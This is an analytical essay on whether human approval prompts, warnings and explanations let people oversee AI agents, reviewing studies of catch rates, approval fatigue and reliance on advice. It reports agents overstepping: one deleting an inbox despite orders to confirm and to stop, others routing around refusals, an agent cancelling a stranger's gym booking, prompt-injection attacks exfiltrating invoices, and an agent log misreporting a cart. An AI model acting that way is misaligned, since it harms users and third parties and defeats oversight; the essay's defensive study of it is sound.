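An instruction to the agent is a limit only if something outside the model enforces it. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, told an agent to "confirm before acting". Yan recounts from a Fast Company report that the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

In 38 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent ignored an instruction it had received. In 28, the instruction was missing when the agent needed it because the software had condensed a long session to save space. A model that followed instructions more reliably would help with the first problem but not the second. An email account that let the agent read messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox in either case.

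Refusing a prompt can fail in a similar way. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and took another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether that route complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agent software let users specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the bookkeeper refuses `git clean -fdx`, the agent may still delete the same files with another command. A read-only invoice folder would protect the invoices from both commands.

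### Harm to other people's systems

Limiting what an agent can do on the user's own computer does little to protect people elsewhere. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes an ABC News account of an Australian man named Andrew, who asked an agent called OpenClaw to book his gym classes. The agent found a way to book several weeks ahead, much further than the gym intended. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It tried cancelling the first person's place, and the cancellation went through.

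Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Andrew asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it said it couldn't.

A sandbox on Andrew's computer or a backup of his files would have made no difference, because the cancelled reservation was in the gym's records. A restricted account should have prevented the cancellation, but the gym's software did not check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. Andrew could not have fixed that. He could have limited the agent to reading the timetable and made the bookings himself, but he would have lost most of the convenience.

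Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), responded by advising people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access. It also recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other people or their services. Approval could have worked well in this case, because nobody needs technical knowledge to refuse a request to "remove another customer from the waiting list". But the prompt would have to describe the action in those words, rather than just show the code the agent is about to send.

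## Whether users' approvals separate dangerous actions from safe ones

Asking a person to approve an agent's actions, as ASD recommends, reduces harm only if people refuse dangerous actions more often than safe ones. We can check this by comparing the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses) with the false alarm rate (the share of safe actions refused).

A high catch rate alone is weak evidence that a user can tell dangerous commands from safe ones. A bookkeeper who refused every prompt would catch every dangerous command, but the agent could never repair the program. If the bookkeeper decided by coin toss instead, they would refuse about half the dangerous commands and half the safe ones, so the approved commands would be as risky on average as the ones the agent proposed. An approval is evidence of safety only if the user refuses a larger share of dangerous commands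 than of safe ones.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, comparing people with its automated check. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

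The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a backstop, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed.

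Users also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention as a person answers more prompts. Part of the drop could instead reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since people who click quickly may get there more often than people who read carefully.

Some users stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

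### How much an approval lowers the risk

Suppose that Claude Code users, who approve 97% of permission prompts, catch dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, and that 1 in every 1,000 commands is dangerous. Out of a million commands, users would approve 970,000, including 864 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. About 0.89 in every 1,000 approved commands would therefore be dangerous.

The risk that an approved command is dangerous equals the original risk multiplied by the share of dangerous commands that users approve, divided by the share of all commands that they approve. Here the multiplier is 0.864/0.97, or 0.89 (unrelated to the automated check's 89%), so an approval lowers the risk by only about a tenth. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, it would lower the risk by about a fiftieth.

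On the same assumptions, a refusal isn't strong evidence of danger either. Users would refuse 30,000 of the million commands, and only 136 of the refused commands would be dangerous.

This calculation combines the 13.6% from paid testers with the 97% from people using the product, because Anthropic did not publish a false alarm rate for the testers. But a better false alarm rate could not make such approvals strong evidence, since a reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and never refused a safe one would still leave about 86% of the original risk.

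The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If only 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The approval rate is worrying because of the catch rate.

The testers' catch rate may not apply to the bookkeeper. The testers had no stake in the files, and someone whose only copies of last year's invoices were in the folder might read more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more likely to catch the danger. The caption to Anthropic's chart of the results also calls them "paid developers", so they could probably read commands better than a bookkeeper can.

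Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if people look worse than its automated check. The post does not list the commands, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. Chance is a smaller concern, because with 1,053 people the margin of error on the catch rate is about two percentage points either way.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a company's live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10.

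Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The automated check did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. For example, manual approval and the automated check could each have the same number of sessions, including 24 seriously harmful ones, all of which were flagged. If the systems flagged 381 sessions in total with manual approval and 1,000 with the automated check, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% despite equal harm.

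Users also chose their own arrangement. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison fits the result of the experiment, but it would be weak evidence on its own.

### When people expect threats

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a timed browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two in three threats, roughly five times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

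Some players caught threats partly by refusing too many safe commands. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

Players missed only 12% of commands that looked destructive, but 35% of commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading a file of passwords. The threat they missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but 65% of players approved the command.

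Players also misjudged safe commands because of how they looked. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although in the game it deleted only files that the computer could rebuild. A command that wiped a folder of invoices could look almost identical.

The game differed from Anthropic's experiment in several ways that could explain the gap. Players knew they were looking for threats and had nothing else to do, while the testers were busy with a coding task. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, but each tester encountered only one. Players had also chosen to play a game about security.

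How often commands are dangerous matters even to someone who reads every prompt. Suppose the bookkeeper notices a warning sign that is ten times as common in dangerous commands as in safe ones. If 34% of commands are dangerous, the sign raises the probability of danger to about 84%, and refusing is an easy choice. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous, the same sign raises it only to about 1%. If replacing a lost folder takes 100 hours and a needless refusal wastes one hour, as assumed earlier, allowing the command is then about as good as refusing it.

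A person can therefore have a lower catch rate at work than in a game without being less perceptive. But this probably explains only part of the testers' result. Anyone who read a clearly dangerous command would have had much stronger evidence than a tenfold sign. It seems more likely that many testers did not read the command, since dozens of safe prompts had given them little reason to.

### Prompts that describe the consequence

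Better approval prompts can help users catch more dangerous actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the bookkeeper's work. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The prompt gives the user no reason to refuse, because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

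Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence, with a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

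Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The share of malicious requests they caught rose from 45% with the short description to 57%, 68% and finally 76%. The share of safe requests they wrongly rejected rose less, from 8% to 14%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising the log helped by an amount small enough to be due to chance, and it didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. With either version of the log, people approved 7 of 30 such requests.

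The better prompts, which stated the consequences, took a median of 33 seconds to answer, compared with 16 seconds for the short description. At 100 prompts a day, that is about 55 minutes instead of 27. A user who found this too much might start to skim, and the experiment was too short to show whether the benefit would last.

Yan's study also used prompts in everyday language. The 34 participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones and only 6% of the necessary ones. Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Twenty-two of them refused to let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, but only 4 refused to let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call.

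Even with such plain wording, about a third of participants approved the deletion. People also sometimes went against their own earlier preferences. In the group that set rules in advance, Yan identified 56 excessive actions that participants had first said the assistant should never take, but later chose to decide on when prompted. Participants approved 24 of these actions.

The table compares the experiments. Its last column shows the share of dangerous actions that people approved divided by the share of safe actions that they approved. An approval multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by this ratio, so a lower ratio means that an approval is better evidence of safety.

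| Test | Dangerous share of prompts | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Effect of approval on the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 14% | Not published | × 0.89, using real users' 97% approval rate |
| scalex.dev's game | 34% | About 66% | No overall figure | Unknown |
| Yan's reviewers | 39% | 60% | 6% | × 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% | × 0.60 |
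| Hossain and colleagues, stated consequence | 50% | 76% | 14% | × 0.28 |

Even in the best result, the odds that an action is dangerous after a user approves it are more than a quarter of what they were before. The high catch rates also come only from tests in which at least a third of the prompts were dangerous. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when dangerous requests are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often such requests occur.

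### Warnings, from phones to agents

People faced similar decisions before AI agents existed. Android phones used to list an app's permissions when someone installed it, and websites ask visitors to accept terms or cookies. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to the permission screens or understood them. They also cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent requests almost automatically when the wording looked familiar.

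Security warnings have sometimes worked. Hossain and colleagues cite a large 2013 field study of browser security warnings, by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, as evidence that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Browser warnings also have an advantage over most permission prompts, because a browser usually shows a warning when it has detected a problem, while an agent may ask about every routine command that the user has not already allowed.

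*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings in a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab. The researchers recruited 303 people, most of whom used AI models frequently or every day, and gave each person three of nine tasks to complete with an agent. Every task contained an attack. In one, text hidden in a job applicant's CV made the agent rank that applicant higher. In another, an email assistant sent personal information to an attacker and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

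| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Correctly described the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 17.2% |

Only 24% of the people who got the opening notice remembered seeing it. Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

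Interruptions worked best when people could easily check the agent's output. In a web search task, the alert raised the share who noticed a problem from about 10% to 50%. In the email task, which needed more checking, the share rose only from about 9% to 15%. The bookkeeper could easily check a warning that names the invoice folder, but after a warning that a command "may be unsafe", they would still have to work out whether it is.

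Technical expertise gave people no clear advantage in noticing attacks. With the opening notice, 6.8% of professionals with advanced computing or coding skills noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of other participants. The professionals also did slightly worse with each of the two stronger warnings. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals noticed, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the agent itself is sound. The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that expertise did harm.

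HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed an attack, not whether they refused an action. Every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms. People who saw an alert may also have reported something unusual simply because the alert itself was unusual, although the rise in correct descriptions suggests that the alert did more than that. The paper reports about 100 people for each warning in its description of the method but 183, 60 and 60 in its results, so the exact differences between the warnings are uncertain.

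The stronger warnings often made participants who missed the attacks trust the agent more afterwards, and some said the alerts had made them feel safer. A bookkeeper could make the same mistake by assuming that an agent with a warning system will always warn them when something is wrong.

Experiencing an attack may make people more careful. Among those who noticed one after a reminder or an alert, more than 90% said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues therefore propose a "security flight simulator" where people can practise safely. They did not test whether participants caught more attacks later, and extra caution could also cause more false alarms.

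### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A person can also oversee an agent by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of oversight on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. One site ticked the box for sharing the user's information in advance, and another added an item to the shopping cart without asking.

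The 22 participants each did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, and could stop the task if they disagreed with what it did. Participants avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone for ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern, equally often for four and less often for two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its figures show ten. For the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

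Much of users' success in avoiding dark patterns may be due to the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and paused for the user's confirmation at the other five. People overseeing Operator avoided those 11 at least 91% of the time, but avoided the other five only between 25% and 82% of the time. They therefore did worst where their judgment mattered most, though only about a dozen people took part in each comparison.

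Participants also noticed less when they watched the agent work. They reported no sign of manipulation in 66% of tasks with the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had chosen and missed the alternatives. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small.

Participants did stop the agent when it behaved unexpectedly, such as by accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. A novice can notice this kind of behavior without understanding the website's tricks. Watching for unexpected behavior works less well with `git clean -fdx`, because the user has no intermediate steps to watch.

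### Careful developers, routine approvals

Developers are best placed to judge commands, but many say they often approve them without trying to. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands, reading secrets and connecting to the internet. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

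Developers who closely reviewed the agent's code were not clearly more careful about its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code stays in the project, where a developer can examine it later, but a command may delete a file or reveal a password without leaving a trace in the code.

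Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who had not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard about more incidents and approved more prompts. Developers working on systems where a failure could injure someone also reported less care with most types of action.

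People reported these habits themselves, and the sample was not representative. Approving without close review can also be reasonable if the agent is working on a copy that nobody needs. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely practitioners monitored an agent depended on the risk they saw in the task, but also on how much time they had and how tired they were.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault. Participants readily recognised faulty work when a test visibly failed, but they often missed silent faults and remained highly confident.

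A clearer display does not always solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Its 12 testers found errors faster than with the existing display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A more informative permission prompt could have the same problem, although this study was much smaller than Hossain and colleagues' and concerned answers to questions, not requests for permission.

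### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested novices with their own files at stake. Anthropic's dangerous prompts were rare, but its testers were developers with nothing of their own at stake. Yan's participants did not work in software, but they supervised the AI through an imaginary day. Hossain and colleagues compared prompt designs, but half of their requests were malicious.

A better experiment would recruit people like the bookkeeper and let them use an agent for several weeks on folders they care about. At an unpredictable moment, the software would ask each person to approve an action that appeared to threaten something in those folders. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt would change, so approving it would do no damage. Participants would have to agree in advance to some deception, without learning what form it would take.

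The researchers would assign people at random to different prompts. Some would see only `git clean -fdx`, others an explanation of the command, and others a list of the folders it would delete. Another group could get the list only for commands that delete something, with no prompts for routine actions, to test whether fewer prompts help people stay attentive. The researchers would also need to include safe deletions to measure false alarms.

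The experiment would have to be large, because each person could face only one or two dangerous prompts before starting to expect them. If each person faced one, the experiment would need about 240 people per design to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 14% and 24%. Four designs would take about 950 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic recruited.

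## Whether people's reliance on advice follows its quality

An agent that asks to run `git clean -fdx` often adds an opinion, for example that the command is safe and will fix the monthly report. If the bookkeeper tended to follow such advice when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, approval could work even for someone who knows nothing about Git. Psychologists were studying how people use advice long before AI agents existed, mostly through questions with numerical answers.

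### The judge-advisor experiment

In a judge-advisor experiment, a person called the judge estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise the first one. Researchers measure how far the judge moved with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge guesses 100 kilometres, the adviser says 160 and the judge then settles on 120. The weight of advice is (120 − 100) / (160 − 100), or one third. A judge who ignored the adviser would score 0, and one who fully adopted the advice would score 1.

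Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 39% of the way towards the advice. The true figure may be lower, because there were signs that studies that found smaller shifts had gone unpublished. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion egocentric discounting. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the adviser's.

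Researchers often treat 50% as the sensible weight to give advice, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates cancels out some of the error. A weight of 39% is nearly as accurate in that case. If each estimate has an expected squared error of 1, averaging reduces it to 0.5, while a weight of 0.39 reduces it to 0.61² + 0.39², or about 0.52.

Discounting advice increases error much more when the adviser is an expert. Suppose the judge's typical error is three times the adviser's, so that their expected squared errors are 9 and 1. The best weight for the advice is then 90%. A judge who moved 48% of the way toward the advice, the average for advisers described as good, would have an expected squared error of about 2.7, compared with 1 for adopting the advice outright. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, also points out that even equal weight undervalues an expert's estimate.

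People gave more weight to advisers who were described as better. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 32% for advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for good ones, though the gap between poor and neutral could be due to chance. Once the researchers accounted for the descriptions, the actual accuracy of the advice no longer predicted how much weight people gave it. People were relying on the adviser's reputation, which works if the reputation is deserved, but much of what the bookkeeper has heard about the agent comes from the company that sells it.

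According to *Too arrogant for their own good*, people are more likely to use advice that is expensive or comes from confident or experienced advisers. Bailey and colleagues found too few studies with data on advisers' confidence to measure its effect. Bonaccio and Dalal's earlier review, *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006), linked low confidence in one's own judgment to greater use of advice. A bookkeeper who feels unsure about a permission prompt may therefore discount the agent's opinion less than the average person receiving advice would.

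Discounting advice may also make more sense outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, argues that the people in these experiments also live in a world where too much trust can be very harmful. An AI agent that has read planted instructions might give bad advice because whoever planted them wanted it to, whereas an adviser in an experiment on city distances usually has no reason to mislead anyone.

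The weight of advice measures how far people move towards the advice they receive, so it doesn't apply directly to a permission prompt, where the user has to allow or refuse. A user deciding whether to let an AI delete a folder can't move 39% of the way towards agreeing, for example. Bailey and colleagues left out choices of this kind.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Other experiments tested whether people treat advice differently when it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people act as a business school's admissions officer and predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first practised on 15 students, where they saw their own predictions, the model's or both, depending on their group, and learned the true result after each student. Everyone then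 chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's.

People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in this task, and almost twice as large in another task about air passengers. But people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not, although 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better than the human. Seeing a person make larger errors did not put participants off human predictions in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues call this pattern algorithm aversion.

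In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that participants relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then told all of them that the answer was about 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Participants who thought the figure came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of many people's guesses.

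These results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and those of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who hadn't seen the model perform also chose it more often than they chose the human. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy.

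*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants to examine when people prefer AI to humans. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the decision did not seem to need personal treatment. For example, they tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. Otherwise they preferred humans, by half a standard deviation, compared with about a quarter when they preferred AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight aversion to AI overall, which varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI.

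By this account, the bookkeeper will probably favour the agent, since a Git command looks technical and impersonal. But whether the business still needs a particular folder is highly specific to the user, so this preference could lead the bookkeeper to defer to the agent on the one point where the agent knows less.

A preference for AI or human advice also does not show whether reliance follows quality. Someone who favours machines in general could follow a bad one as readily as a good one.

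### Two rates, not one

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. A full measure therefore needs both the share of correct advice that a person follows and the share of wrong advice that they reject.

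A single score can hide a user's failure to reject wrong advice. If an agent is right 99 times in 100, a user who always follows it makes 99 good decisions but also accepts the one wrong recommendation. In the review, this counts as compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

A change to the software can also improve one rate and worsen the other. Suppose an agent gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are correct, and its maker adds a persuasive explanation to each:

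| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Good decisions in total | 66 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

Although the total has gone up by 12, the user with explanations now accepts 14 pieces of wrong advice instead of 10. If a lost folder wastes 100 hours and a needless refusal wastes one, as assumed earlier, the loss rises from 1,024 hours to 1,408.

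Measures designed to make people more cautious reduced over-reliance on language models but did not improve appropriate reliance in a 2025 comparison by Bo and colleagues, as summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

### Explanations for people who cannot check the answer

In their own experiment, Palod and colleagues put participants in a position closer to the bookkeeper's than most studies do. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, which the participants mostly could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from an AI model, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was right. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

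The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. The last column of the table gives the factor by which a person's acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong, as in the earlier comparison of approval experiments.

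| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Effect of acceptance on the odds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | × 0.90 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 49% | × 0.77 |
| Full written reasoning | 75% | 46% | × 0.72 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% | × 0.78 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | × 0.69 |

As in the example above, the one-sided argument led people to accept more of the right answers but also slightly more of the wrong ones. Presenting arguments both for and against an answer led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues recommend it.

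They also conclude that written reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't fully support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Those who saw the summary accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones, although the paper credits only the two-sided arguments with improving both rates. People were more accurate with any of the four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone.

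Any of these differences could be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With samples that small, two groups could easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance, and only the largest effects on right answers come near that size. The safest reading is that no display helped much. Even with the best one, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

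The results were even weaker when participants said they did not know how to solve a problem. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Participants judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 51% with the one-sided argument, 57% with the summary or the two-sided arguments, and 59% with the full reasoning.

The bookkeeper may be worse off than these participants. Palod and colleagues chose people with a school background in science because, for anyone with less, "every explanation is equally opaque". An explanation of Git's options would be just as opaque to someone who has never used Git. But the bookkeeper knows what the invoices are for, and the participants had no such private knowledge that could expose a mistake.

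People's sense of having been helped was a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other display. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Palod and colleagues suggest that reasoning that seemed poor often came with a wrong answer. If so, a bookkeeper has some reason to hold back when an agent's explanation is confusing, but learns little from finding it satisfying.

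The answers came from DeepSeek R1, an early-2025 model far less capable than current ones, and the researchers deliberately made half of the answers wrong. The experiment therefore does not measure how often agents err today. A newer model might explain its rare mistakes more persuasively or be better at admitting doubt, and either would change how people respond.

### Reviewing what an agent did

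Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar evidence when they redesigned the display for an agent that used GPT-5 to find information on websites. The 12 participants judged 73% of the agent's results correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. When people accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one.

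Participants often checked what was easy to check, such as a sum or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed errors elsewhere. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. Clearing out leftover files with `git clean -fdx` also sounds reasonable, but the command can delete files the user needs.

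The record of what an agent did can be wrong. One participant ordered a pizza through the agent, whose log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items.

All of these participants worked for a large technology company and could use the browser to redo the task themselves. Many did, which may explain why the display made so little difference. A novice who cannot redo the agent's work would depend more on the display, which could help or mislead them.

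### When explanations help

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which explanations from ChatGPT made people less accurate when its answer was wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But explanations can also stop people from accepting wrong suggestions if they make checking a suggestion easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026). This could explain much of the disagreement between studies. As with warnings, the bookkeeper can easily check an explanation that names the invoice folder, but not one about the x option.

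Links to sources also seem to help only people who use them. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. When Google shows an AI-written summary above its search results, fewer than 1% of people click through to check it, according to figures in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*.

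*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work on language models which found that people may respond to consistency more than to truth. Checking for consistency is a reasonable way to spot a nervous liar, but an agent that has mistaken invoices for clutter can give consistent answers based on that mistake.

People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI model's answer to evidence in research papers. Its 26 participants reported trusting the model less than with an ordinary display, but how much they relied on it did not change significantly, though several had little time to edit the answers. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that people's trust did not always match the quality of a response, and that some participants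 ignored explanations when they felt sure of the subject. Users' survey answers about whether they trust their agent are therefore weak evidence of how they will respond to the agent's prompts.

### Stated confidence

An agent could state how sure it is, which in principle would suit the bookkeeper well because using a probability takes no knowledge of Git. Under the 1% limit on risk worked out earlier, the bookkeeper could approve an action if the agent was 99.5% sure that it would delete nothing the bookkeeper needs, but not if the agent was only 95% sure.

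The number has to be accurate, though. Palod and colleagues cite research finding that language models were often overconfident, particularly on specialised subjects. That research dates from 2024, so its figures may not describe current models, but a novice would struggle to check whether they do. By the rule of three, the bookkeeper would need to see about 600 such claims without a loss to be reasonably confident that "99.5% sure" was not an overstatement.

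Confidence scores have limits even when an AI system reports them honestly. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, also cited by Palod and colleagues, people who saw an AI system's confidence score adjusted their trust to match it, but their decisions did not become more accurate. They could not tell which answers with the same score were wrong. The bookkeeper would have the same trouble telling which of two commands was unsafe if the agent rated them equally safe, unless one named a folder the bookkeeper recognised.

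### Making people think first

Some designs make people think before they can accept advice, for example by asking them for their own answer first, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that it may curb over-reliance but requires more effort. That effort is a serious drawback for someone who answers dozens of prompts a day.

It also assumes that the person has an answer to give. Suppose the software asks the bookkeeper how likely `git clean -fdx` is to be safe. The bookkeeper has no idea and says 50%, and the agent then says 99.9%. If the bookkeeper treats the 50% as a real estimate and moves the usual 39% of the way toward the agent's figure, the result is about 69%. Anyone who reasoned like this would refuse nearly every safe command, because they would give most of the weight to a first guess that contained no information.

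It would make more sense to ask about something the bookkeeper knows. Before showing the command, the software could ask which folders the business must not lose, then compare the answer with what the command would delete. People would still commit to an answer before the agent's opinion could influence them, which is the useful part of forcing.

### No first estimate and little feedback

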